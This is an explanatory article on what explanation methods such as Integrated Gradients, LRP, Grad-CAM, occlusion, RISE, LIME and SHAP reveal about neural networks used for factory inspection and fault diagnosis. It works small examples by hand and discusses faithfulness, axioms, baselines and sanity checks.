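# What explanation methods can and cannot reveal about the decisions of neural networks in industrial production

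## Which decisions do neural networks make in a factory, and what would explain one?

Manufacturers use neural networks to inspect parts, monitor machines and chemical processes for faults, forecast wear and schedule work. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Engineers don't write its rule for telling a good weld from a bad one; a training procedure finds constants that reproduce the right answers on a set of examples. The resulting function is usually far too big for anyone to read as a rule. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that tries to make such networks' outputs understandable. Its methods produce something a person can look at for a given output, most often a picture of the part with colours over the pixels that contributed most to it. Whether such a picture explains the decision depends on what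 the person wanted to know, which varies widely among people in a factory.

### From the camera to the reject gate

An image enters a network as a long list of numbers. Gramelt, Höfer and Schmid (2024), in *Interactive Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial Settings*, photographed aluminium weld seams at 1600 by 1200 pixels and shrank each picture to 224 by 224 for the network. That leaves about 50,000 pixels with three colour values each, so some 150,000 inputs. (It also means that a crack three pixels wide in the photograph is less than one pixel wide by the time the network processes it. No explanation of the network can point to detail that the shrinking has already removed.)

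The first layer computes many weighted sums of neighbouring inputs, multiplying each input by a constant, the weight, and adding up the results. Then it applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. The next layer does the same with the output of the first, and a "deep" network has many such layers. Because of the nonlinear steps, the effect of a pixel depends on the values of other pixels, which is a large part of why explaining the output takes a separate method. Without these steps, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum with a single fixed weight per pixel.

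The last layer returns a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 for "defective". In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) write the network as a function *f* with weights θ, which turns an input *x* into an estimate of a target *y*. Training runs through examples with known *y*, measures how far off the estimates are, and shifts each weight a little to reduce the error. In the usual inspection system, the weights then stay fixed, so the same image always gives the same score.

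A controller opens the reject gate when the network's score exceeds a threshold that somebody has set. A low threshold scraps good parts, while a high one raises the false negative rate, the share of defective items that the system passes as good. An explanation of why the system rejected a part must therefore include the threshold, which is set outside the network. With identical weights and pixels, a part that scores 0.55 goes to scrap on a line with a threshold of 0.5 and to the customer on a line with a threshold of 0.6.

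### What the networks do, and what their errors cost

The weld-seam system performs visual defect classification, which it learns from labelled images of good and bad products. Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing*, list castings, paint, solder joints and cutting tools among the other things factories inspect this way. On the weld seams, the four network designs that Gramelt and colleagues trained reached accuracies between 83% and 94%. Accuracy counts missed defects and false alarms equally, although they have different consequences for a manufacturer. Accuracy also depends on the mix of images. Of the 413 images, 139 show correct seams, 164 show irregular seams and 110 show plates with no seam. The plates with no seam count as defective and make up about 40% of the defective cases, and they are presumably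 easier to classify than the irregular seams.

Well-run factories produce few defective parts, and nobody can list in advance every way a part may go wrong. Anomaly detection therefore learns from good parts only. One well-known method is PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*. It uses a network already trained on everyday photographs and leaves the weights unchanged. PatchCore runs images of good parts through this network and, for each small patch of an image, stores a list of values from the middle layers in a memory bank. For a new part, it computes the same kind of list for each patch and finds the distance to the nearest stored one. The largest of these distances is the basis of the anomaly score, which measures how far the part departs from the normal examples, so one odd patch is enough to flag the part.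 In a common set-up described in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), each image has 784 patches, so 200 to 300 good images produce some 200,000 lists, which PatchCore then reduces to a smaller set that still covers the same range.

This procedure doesn't use any definition of a defect, so a crack can produce a large distance, but so can a drop of oil or a shinier alloy from a new supplier. Its typical errors are therefore rejecting parts with harmless differences and passing flaws that resemble normal texture.

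Fault diagnosis uses sensor readings taken over time. *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021) describes chemical, paper and cement plants whose control systems provide several hundred signals. One network may only detect that the process is no longer running normally, while another uses the signals, alarms and vibration readings to give each known fault a score. If the diagnosis is wrong, a crew may lose time at the wrong valve while the real fault continues. Microphones and vibration sensors on pumps, fans and bearings provide the readings for diagnosing faults in single machines.

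A network can use similar data to forecast a component's remaining life, measured in hours or load cycles until it fails. The direction of the error matters more than its size, because a forecast that is too short leads the plant to replace a healthy bearing, while one that is too long leads to an unplanned stop, or something worse if the component contains pressure. The planner sets the threshold and may order the repair once the forecast drops below, say, 200 hours.

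Scheduling by reinforcement learning differs from the other decisions because there is no list of right answers to train on. The network learns by trial and error, normally in a simulation of the plant. It receives the state of the shop (queues, free machines, due dates) and scores each job that could go next. As the simulation continues, training adjusts the network's weights using a numerical reward, for example for orders finished on time. A bad choice leaves machines idle and delays deliveries, often hours later. The question of why the system chose a particular job therefore partly concerns events that had not yet happened when it chose.

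Scheduling seldom endangers anyone directly, but the other uses can. A missed crack can injure people when the part carries a load, as can a missed process fault when the plant contains something hot, toxic or under pressure. Some networks are used only for safety. Cameras around a robot or a press feed a network that scores whether a person is present, and if the score stays too low when someone is there, the machine keeps running. In each of these cases the dangerous error triggers no alarm, so no explanation of an alarm is displayed. An engineer could also compute explanations for the items the system passed, but a busy line passes thousands a day, and there is no obvious reason to examine one more closely than another.

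Applications differ in how many safeguards stand between the network's score and any harm. In 2021, Kotriwala and colleagues, most of whom worked at the automation company ABB, proposed that machine learning in the process industry is mostly used to advise a human, who remains responsible for the decision. They presented this as a thesis that still needed testing. At an inspection station with an automatic gate, nobody reviews the score before the gate moves.

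### Four questions in one "why"

Suppose a camera station photographs a machined aluminium housing, and the picture shows a bright streak beside the bore. The network returns a score of 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.50, so the housing drops into the reject bin. Why did the system reject the housing?

An inspector may want to know which pixels affected the score. The usual answer is a set of attributions, numbers that give each input's share in one output of the network. Drawn as colours over the image, they form a heatmap, which in this case highlights the streak. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines the problem narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into contributions, and warns against reading the contributions as causal effects. Most methods compute them relative to a chosen reference, such as a black image or a typical good part, so a different reference may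 change the numbers even if the network and the housing stay the same.

The heatmap highlights a spot but doesn't show what pattern the network responded to there. The pattern could be a scratch, a reflection of the lamp or a smear of coolant. If reflections happened to accompany the defective housings in the training pictures, the network may be right for the wrong reason, which researchers call the Clever Hans effect. The heatmap for this housing would look much the same either way, but the network could make mistakes once the lamp moves.

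A process engineer will care less about pixels than about what scratched the housing. The cause may be a worn gripper or a metal chip in the fixture, neither of which is in the picture. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) points out that explanation methods, by default, explain the model and not the world. Haufe and colleagues go further and argue that explaining even a perfect model can mislead the engineer. In an example adapted to the housing, the brightness measured beside the bore is that of the lamp, which drifts between 40 and 70, plus 30 if there is a scratch. A reading of 70 can then come from a scratched part under a dim lamp or a good part under a bright one. A corner of the picture shows only bare conveyor belt, so its brightness depends on the lamp alone. The network does best by subtracting the corner reading from the reading beside the bore, which gives 30 for a scratched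 part and 0 for a good one. The corner therefore influences the calculation, although it has no connection with scratches. Haufe and colleagues call such an input a suppressor variable and show that many popular attribution methods give it importance. An engineer who sees the corner highlighted in a heatmap and takes it as a clue will search the conveyor for a cause that isn't there.

A manager may be thinking of installing the same system on a second line. When she asks why the network rejected the housing, she wants to know how it would treat other cases, such as a scratch elsewhere, another alloy or a new lamp. She needs a global explanation, which describes the network across inputs, for instance "the score rises with any bright line longer than five millimetres, wherever it lies". The heatmap is a local explanation, which concerns one output for one input. It is compatible with that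 rule and with many others, so she can't infer from it which rule the network follows.

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) calls the idea of an explanation without a purpose the most important misconception in the field. The housing example supports this, because the same heatmap may be good enough for the inspector, give the process engineer a place to start looking, and be nearly useless to the manager.

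### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most of the methods in use are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a network after it has been trained, without changing it. The explanation comes from a separate calculation, so it may not match the one that produced the decision. PatchCore is a partial exception. Its score is computed from the same distances that its map shows, so there is no doubt about which patch was decisive. But the map doesn't explain why the values for that patch lie so far from the stored ones, because those values come from a deep network.

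*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is about networks that process language, but its distinction between faithfulness and plausibility applies just as well to images. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network used, and plausibility is how well it matches what a person expects to see. A heatmap over the streak is plausible because an inspector would have looked there too. If the network in fact responded to a reflection on the rim, the heatmap is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination when someone acts on the belief that it is true. A heatmap can also be faithful but implausible. If it highlights the conveyor belt, people may discard it because it looks like nonsense.

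An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the network is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the network reached its answers.

The weld-seam study shows how hard it is to tell whether a network or its explanation is at fault. Gramelt and colleagues had an expert mark the flaws in the defective images, then checked how often the strongest pixel of the heatmap fell inside the marked region. For their most accurate network (94%), it did so in 13% of cases with one explanation method and 22% with another. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that similarity to human markings is a common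 measure of plausibility, but this measure cannot show what went wrong here. The heatmaps may have correctly shown that the network relied on something other than the flaws, in which case the network needs improving. Or the network may have used the flaws and the heatmaps failed to show it, in which case the explanation method needs improving.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who already knew what the network was doing would not need the explanation. Researchers can instead experiment on the network itself. In a deletion test, for example, they remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measure how fast the network's confidence falls. Such tests also rest on assumptions. Researchers can inspect every weight and intermediate value, but they cannot read the reason for a decision directly from them,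 so they have to use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and identifying the tasks and kinds of input for which a method is faithful enough to use.

### The MVTec AD images

Researchers often test inspection methods on MVTec AD, a public dataset from the machine-vision company MVTec. It contains 5,354 images in 15 product categories: ten kinds of object, such as screws, bottles and hazelnuts, and five textures, such as leather and wood. The 3,629 training images show only good items. The 1,725 test images include defective items, each with a mask that marks the defect pixel by pixel. The mask describes the item, not the network's decision, so a heatmap that matches it locates the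 defect correctly but may not show which pixels the network used.

The dataset's images are also easier to judge than a factory's, because its makers produced the defects by hand and took the pictures under controlled light. *ISP-AD*, which presents a dataset with real defects from a screen-printing line, points out that most public collections favour ideal imaging conditions and so lead people to overestimate how well methods will do in production. On MVTec AD, methods already score close to the maximum. Roth and colleagues reported up to 99.6% for PatchCore in 2021 on a measure called AUROC, the chance that a random defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a random good one. *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports between 98.3% and 99.0% for its new method and two strong rivals. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a production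 line needs one, so even these figures do not determine the line's false negative rate.

Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) responded in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* with harder scenes: transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and changes in lighting. The methods they evaluated averaged below 60% on these scenes. That figure and the 99% can't be compared directly, because the newer one is for a different measure, which scores how well the marked area covers each defect. On the older dataset, though, the best methods were within about one percentage point of each other on that same measure.

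## How do the methods work out which inputs drove an output?

To tell an inspector which pixels raised the housing's score to 0.91, a method has to divide that number among some 150,000 inputs. The network doesn't do this itself, and there is more than one reasonable way to do it. Some methods use the network's internals, such as its weights and intermediate values. Others use only its inputs and outputs, altering the picture and recording how the output changes. A third group alters the picture many times, then fits a simple model to the results or averages over them.

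A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose an alarm unit reads a temperature *t* and a pressure *p*, both on a scale from 0 (cold, unpressurised) to 1 (high), and computes

f(t, p) = max(0, 2t + p − 1).

This is a single neuron that computes a weighted sum, adds a constant of −1 (the bias), and applies one nonlinear step. The current reading is t = 1, p = 1, so the output is 2. The output is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only the temperature is high, and 0 when only the pressure is high. The effect of pressure therefore depends on the temperature, and the methods differ mainly in how they handle this dependence.

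### Methods that use the network's internals

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast the output rises when one input rises very slightly and the others stay the same. At the alarm unit's current reading, the gradient is 2 for temperature and 1 for pressure. Training already relies on gradients, so the software can compute them for all inputs at once. For an image with any number of pixels, it runs the network forward once and then works backwards once from the output, multiplying the gradients of successive layers. This requires access to the weights.

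These gradients are rates of change, not shares of the output. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the value of its input. Both inputs are 1, so the results are again 2 and 1. They add up to 3, more than the output of 2, because the bias of −1 is not attributed to either input.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show a worse problem with an even smaller network, 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient attributes none of the output to x, even though x is the only input. Similarly, the gradient can attribute little to a scratch when an inspection network's score for "defective" is already close to 1, because making the scratch slightly fainter hardly changes the score.

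Their own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this by collecting gradients on the way from a baseline *x′* to the actual input *x*. For a picture, the way might begin at a black image and continue through brighter and brighter versions of the photograph. The attribution of input *i* is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In words, it is the change in the input times the average gradient along the way. From the baseline (0, 0), the alarm unit's inputs pass through the points (α, α), where the weighted sum is 3α − 1. The output stays at 0 until α reaches 1/3. The gradients are therefore 0 for the first third of the way and 2 and 1 for the rest, which gives 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 for temperature and 1 × 2/3 = 0.67 for pressure. Together they make 2, the whole difference between the output at the reading and the output at the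 baseline.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. For the alarm unit, ten equal steps give attributions of 1.4 and 0.7, which add up to 5% too much. A single step gives 2 and 1, the same as gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is off. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass.

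Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, so that the total stays the same at every layer. Suppose an amount Rⱼ has reached neuron *j*. The basic rule divides it among the neuron's inputs in proportion to what each contributed to the weighted sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from input *i* to neuron *j*. In the alarm unit, temperature contributed 2 to the sum and pressure contributed 1, so temperature gets two thirds of the output (1.33) and pressure gets one third (0.67). The result matches Integrated Gradients because there is only one neuron and the baseline is zero. In deeper networks the two can differ.

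The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator approaches zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes one variant that adds a small constant to the denominator and another that gives extra weight to positive contributions. Some researchers also use different rules in different layers, so two heatmaps labeled "LRP" may come from different calculations. All the variants need the network's weights and intermediate values, and a suitable rule for every type of layer, but they take only one forward and one backward pass. The user doesn't choose a baseline for LRP, but the method may still use one implicitly. In a network without biases that uses the same nonlinear step as the alarm unit, the variant with the small constant reduces to gradient times input, which amounts to comparing the input with one of all zeros.

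Grad-CAM doesn't try to score individual pixels. It applies to networks whose layers produce feature maps, which are coarse grids of values. Each map has high values wherever a certain pattern occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps Aᵏ of one layer, usually the last, and averages the gradient of the class score over all positions of each map to get a weight αₖ. At every position of the grid it then computes

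L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The software enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph and usually rescales its values to run from 0 to 1. The whole procedure takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which can stop at the chosen layer.

The result shows where the layer contained patterns that count towards the class, but it doesn't divide the score among the parts of the picture. An inspector can't compare the colours on two housings, because rescaling gives even a very weak map a maximum of 1. Setting negative values to zero also removes the evidence against the class. The grid may also be coarse. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, applied Grad-CAM to wafer maps, small pictures that record which chips on a silicon wafer failed. The pictures measure 64 by 64 pixels, but the last stage of one of the networks, Swin-Tiny,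 has a grid of only 2 by 2. Each value therefore covers a quarter of the picture, and the smooth outline of the coloured area comes entirely from the enlargement.

Averaging the gradients can also move the highlight to the wrong place. Suppose a layer has a single feature map with the values 4 and 1 at two positions, and the gradient of the class score is 0 at the first position and 2 at the second. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM returns 4 and 1 and highlights the first position, even though the score doesn't respond to it. A later variant, HiResCAM, multiplies each value by its own gradient and returns 0 and 2. The two methods agree for networks that average each feature map over all positions just before a final weighted sum, because each map's gradient is then the same at every position.

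Attention Rollout is a method for transformers, which cut a picture into patches and keep a list of values for each. ViT-Tiny, another network Jia and colleagues examined, divides a wafer map into 256 patches of 4 by 4 pixels and adds an extra entry, the class token, from which it computes its final scores. Each of its twelve layers updates every entry with a weighted mixture of all the entries. These weights, called attention, are never negative and add up to 1. A layer has several sets of them (three in ViT-Tiny), which Rollout averages into one matrix A. Because each layer also carries its old values forward, Rollout replaces A with ½A + ½I, where I is the identity matrix, and then multiplies the matrices of all layers. The class token's row of the product, laid out as a picture, is the heatmap.

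In an example with two layers and two patches, the class token draws only on patch 1 in both layers, and patch 1 draws only on patch 2 in the first layer. Rollout gives patch 1 a share of 0.5, patch 2 a share of 0.25 and the class token a share of 0.25. Patch 2 gets its share through patch 1, although the class token never draws on patch 2 directly.

The shares estimate how much of each patch has reached the class token. They don't refer to any particular class, so a map for "scratch" would be identical to one for "edge ring". Because they can't be negative, they also can't mark evidence against the decision. Rollout leaves out everything else the network does to the values between the attention steps. However, it needs no gradient, only the attention weights from one forward pass. Swin-Tiny is also a transformer but has no class token, so Jia and colleagues explained it with Grad-CAM.

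### Methods that alter the input

Occlusion needs nothing from inside the network. An engineer covers a patch of the picture with a reference value such as grey, runs the network again and records the drop in the score:

f(x) − f(x with the patch covered).

Repeating this at every position gives a heatmap. For a 224 × 224 pixel image and a 16-pixel square moved in steps of 8 pixels, this takes 27 × 27 = 729 extra forward passes.

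In the alarm unit, setting the temperature to 0 lowers the output from 2 to 0, and setting the pressure to 0 lowers it from 2 to 1. Occlusion therefore assigns 2 to the temperature and 1 to the pressure. Each number is easy to interpret as the drop in output when only that input is missing, but they add up to 3 because half of the output requires both inputs and occlusion counts that half twice. When inputs are redundant, the total is too small. If a unit takes the higher of two thermometer readings and both thermometers show the same value, covering either one changes nothing, so both get 0. A housing with two scratches, either of which is enough for rejection, could produce the same result.

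On a production line, the covering itself may distort the result. A grey square on a machined surface looks unlike anything in the training data, and a network that learned to flag unusual patches may give the housing a higher score with the square than without it.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many parts of the picture at once, at random. If M is a random mask and I is the image, the value of pixel λ is

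S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1],

which is the average score over all masks that leave this pixel visible. In practice, the software runs the network on a large number of masked images and averages the masks, weighting each by the score it produced. Petsiuk and colleagues don't hide pixels independently, because scattered small changes can make the score jump erratically, and because the number of possible masks would be so large that a sample could hardly represent them. They draw a small grid of cells that are on or off, enlarge it with soft edges to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount.

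Jia and colleagues used 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid, so each heatmap took 4,000 forward passes. If one pass takes 5 milliseconds, a heatmap takes 20 seconds. That is fast enough for an engineer investigating a complaint, but too slow for explaining every part on a line that finishes one each second. The grid also limits detail. On the MVTec AD photographs, which they had reduced to 256 pixels, each cell is 32 pixels wide, and they considered this possibly too coarse for fine defects.

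Suppose the masks hide each input of the alarm unit half the time. When the temperature is visible, the output is 1 or 2, which averages 1.5. When the pressure is visible, the output is 0 or 2, which averages 1. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes these averages in the same way, as the mean prediction when a given pixel is included. A third sensor with a weight of 0 would score 0.75, the average over the four combinations of the other two, even though the network ignores it. A RISE heatmap therefore shows only which pixels score higher than others.

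### Methods that fit or average over many altered inputs

LIME replaces the network near one input with a linear model that a person can read. For a photograph, the software first groups neighbouring pixels into patches, the superpixels. It then switches off random selections of them, records the network's score each time and looks for the weighted sum of the on/off switches that best reproduces the scores. Formally, it chooses the model *g* that minimises

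Σ_z π(z) × (f(x_z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where z is a selection, x_z is the picture altered in that way, and π(z) gives more weight to pictures that resemble the original. The term Ω is a penalty for complicated models, which keeps the number of patches in the explanation small. The attributions are the coefficients of *g*. LIME needs only the network's outputs, one forward pass for each altered picture, and because the selections are random, two runs may give slightly different heatmaps.

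The alarm unit has only four selections, so the fit is easy to compute without a penalty. If the actual reading has a weight of 1, the two versions with one input switched off have a weight of 1/2 each, and the version with both off has a weight of 1/4, the best fit is −0.44 + 1.67t + 0.67p. With equal weights it is −0.25 + 1.5t + 0.5p. The attributions therefore depend on how nearness to the actual reading is defined, which someone has to decide for each application. The first model predicts 1.89 at the actual reading, where the unit's output is 2, because no weighted sum can reproduce all four outputs.

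SHAP uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a team among its members. Start with all inputs at the baseline, switch them to their actual values one after another, and record how much each switch changes the output. The result depends on the order, so average over all orders. If the alarm unit's temperature comes first, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the pressure then raises it to 2, which gives each input 1. If the pressure comes first, it changes nothing, and the temperature gets the full 2. The averages are 1.5 for temperature and 0.5 for pressure. In general,

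φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where *d* is the number of inputs, S runs through all sets of inputs that don't contain *i*, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*.

Calculating Shapley values exactly for d inputs requires all 2ᵈ combinations of them. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that serves as a standard test for fault diagnosis. The process has 41 measurements and 12 control settings, and these 53 inputs have 2⁵³, or about nine quadrillion, combinations. Software therefore uses only a sample of the combinations. KernelSHAP, a popular method, fits a linear model to the sample much as LIME does, but weights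 the combinations so that the result would equal the Shapley values if all of them were used.

The values also depend on what the software fills in for the inputs outside S. It may use the baseline or readings from other times, regardless of the inputs in S. This creates combinations such as a high temperature with no pressure, which a sealed vessel may never reach. Alternatively, it can fill in whatever normally accompanies the readings in S. Suppose the pressure in the vessel always follows the temperature and the vessel is nearly always cold. A reading of 1 from either sensor then implies a reading of 1 from the other and an output of 2. Whichever input comes first gets nearly all the credit, so the averages are about 1 and 1 instead of 1.5 and 0.5. With this second version, even a sensor with a weight of 0 would get half the credit if it always moved with the only sensor the unit used.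 The first version is closer to what the network used, while the second also reflects how readings vary together in the plant. Researchers have argued for both, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that anyone who publishes SHAP values state which version they used.

The table lists the results for the alarm unit, using 0 in place of missing inputs. It omits Grad-CAM and Rollout because the unit has no feature maps or attention.

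| Method | Temperature | Pressure | Sum | Passes for one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | usually 20–300 forward and backward |
| LRP, basic rule | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Occlusion | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 per covered position |
| RISE | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | thousands |
| LIME, weights 1, ½, ¼ | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 1 per altered input |
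| Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2^d, or a sample |

Every method gives temperature the highest value, ranging from one and a half times the value for pressure (RISE) to three times (Shapley). The unit's one-line formula is known, so these differences don't come from uncertainty about the unit.

Similar differences occur in large networks. Gravanis and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients and SHAP values for a network that diagnoses faults in the Tennessee Eastman process. For a fault in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, both methods gave by far the highest values to the reactor temperature and the cooling valve. Integrated Gradients put the valve first (5.01 against 4.34), while SHAP put the temperature first (5.74 against 4.00). For a fault in the composition of a feed, the two methods ranked entirely different sensors highest. Gravanis and colleagues had normalised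 the values to make the methods comparable, so the values no longer sum to a quantity in the network's output. They appear to be centred on zero. If so, the small negative values of most sensors only mean below-average importance, but an operator could easily mistake them for evidence against the fault.

### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that could reliably distinguish a faulty network from a faulty attribution method or from the effects of altering the pictures. They therefore set out properties, or axioms, that any attribution method should satisfy, and looked for a method that satisfied them.

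Completeness requires the attributions to add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have this property, while occlusion, RISE and plain gradients don't. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. The 1.33 for temperature is 1.33 units of alarm output, and a negative number would mean that the input lowered the output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) emphasizes that the method accounts for the whole change. Completeness doesn't determine how the total is split, though, so a split of 0 and 2 would also satisfy it.

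Sensitivity has two parts. The first requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Gradients fail this test, as the flat stretch at x = 2 showed. The rule only covers differences in a single feature, so occlusion doesn't break it by giving 0 to both redundant thermometers, whose readings both differ from the baseline. The second part requires that an input on which the function doesn't depend gets zero. RISE fails this test, as does the version of SHAP that fills in values that usually accompany a reading. A method that passes it won't send an engineer to a sensor the network doesn't use, but it may still send her to one that has nothing to do with the fault. The conveyor-belt corner in the housing example did influence the score, so a non-zero attribution is right by this standard.

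Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions, however their layers are built. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of such networks:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) and g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂)).

At x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, both networks return 1. They differ only in whether they subtract the constant 1 before or after the inner step. Under the basic LRP rule, the first network's inner steps contribute 3 and −1, so the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5. The second network's inner steps contribute 2 and −1, so the attributions are 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists LRP as implementation-invariant under its standard rules, but this example uses only the simplest of those rules, so the claim can't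 hold in general.

A plant might run into this when an engineer merges layers to make a network run faster on the camera's own processor. The decisions stay the same, but an LRP heatmap may change. The axiom usually doesn't cover retraining, because a retrained network rarely computes exactly the same function. Someone who wants to know how a network arrives at its output, rather than what the output depends on, may not want this property, because they have reason to treat the original and merged networks differently.

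A few further axioms leave very few methods to choose from. Shapley proved that only his value satisfies completeness, the zero rule for irrelevant inputs, equal treatment of interchangeable inputs and additivity, which means that the attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of the attributions for each. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that among the methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input, only Integrated Gradients treats interchangeable inputs equally. The two methods can still give different attributions for the same output.

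Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), which could describe a production line where two machines work in sequence and the slower one sets the output. If the first machine can make 1 part a minute and the second can make 3, the line makes 1. With a standstill as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the slower machine, because only that machine's speed limits the line along the straight path from standstill to these speeds. Shapley values give each machine half the credit, because neither produces anything without the other. They concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

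### Choosing a baseline

So far, the baseline for the alarm unit has been (0, 0). If we instead use t = 1, p = 0, a vessel that is hot but not under pressure, the unit's output at the baseline is 1, and it rises by 1 from there to the input being explained. Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all attribute 0 to the temperature, which hasn't changed, and the full 1 to the pressure.

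Temperature gets most of the credit in the first comparison and none in the second, although the unit and the reading are the same. Both answers are correct because they answer different questions. The first explains why the output is 2 rather than 0, as it would be for a cold vessel at rest, and the second explains why it is 2 rather than 1, as it would be for a hot vessel without pressure. If this vessel always runs hot, an operator who wants to know what changed before the alarm needs the second comparison, because the first would direct her to a temperature that is the same every day.

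In a plant, the baseline should be the state that the person asking about an alarm has in mind for comparison, such as normal running for the current product, the hour before the alarm or the last good batch. An all-zeros baseline is convenient in software, but its meaning depends on how the engineers scaled the data. It represents every sensor at its average reading if they subtracted the averages, or every sensor at its lowest value at once if they scaled each sensor's range to run from 0 to 1.

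Using an average state as the baseline needs care when a plant has several normal states. Suppose the vessel spends half its time at (0, 0) and half at (1, 0). The average state is (0.5, 0), which never occurs, and from this baseline both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give each input 1. Computing Shapley values from each of the two real states and averaging them gives each input 0.75. The totals differ because the unit's output is 0 at the average state but averages 0.5 over the two real ones. Averaging over the real states at least compares the alarm only with states that occur.

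For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture as the baseline, since it contains no objects and the network's score for it is normally near zero. They advise checking this, because a user can read the attributions as parts of the output only if the baseline's score is near zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* considers a baseline of zeros almost always wrong for images and prefers a blurred or average picture. This matters for inspection because many defects are dark. Integrated Gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline a black pixel gets an attribution of exactly 0, however strongly the network responds to it. A black pore could be the reason a casting was rejected and still be blank in the heatmap, while the brighter metal around it is coloured. Using a photograph of a good casting as the baseline would avoid this, provided that both castings lie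 in the same position. Otherwise, every edge that has shifted by a few pixels also counts as a difference.

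## Does a heatmap show the evidence an inspection network used?

A heatmap can be computed correctly and still depend very little on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing for this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, which erases what it learned, and then computing the heatmap again. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't be showing anything the network learned.

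### Scrambling the weights

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested heatmap methods mainly on Inception v3, a network trained on photographs of everyday objects. The first experiment scrambled the network's layers in 17 stages, from the last layer back towards the input, and computed new heatmaps at each stage. A second experiment trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but could only guess on new ones, so a useful explanation of them should differ from that of a network trained on the correct labels.

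The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their heatmaps changed when layers were randomised. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same heatmap however many layers were random. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. A scratch on a milled surface may be the only sharp edge in its neighbourhood, so an edge detector would highlight it too. An inspector would find the heatmap convincing but learn nothing about the network from it.

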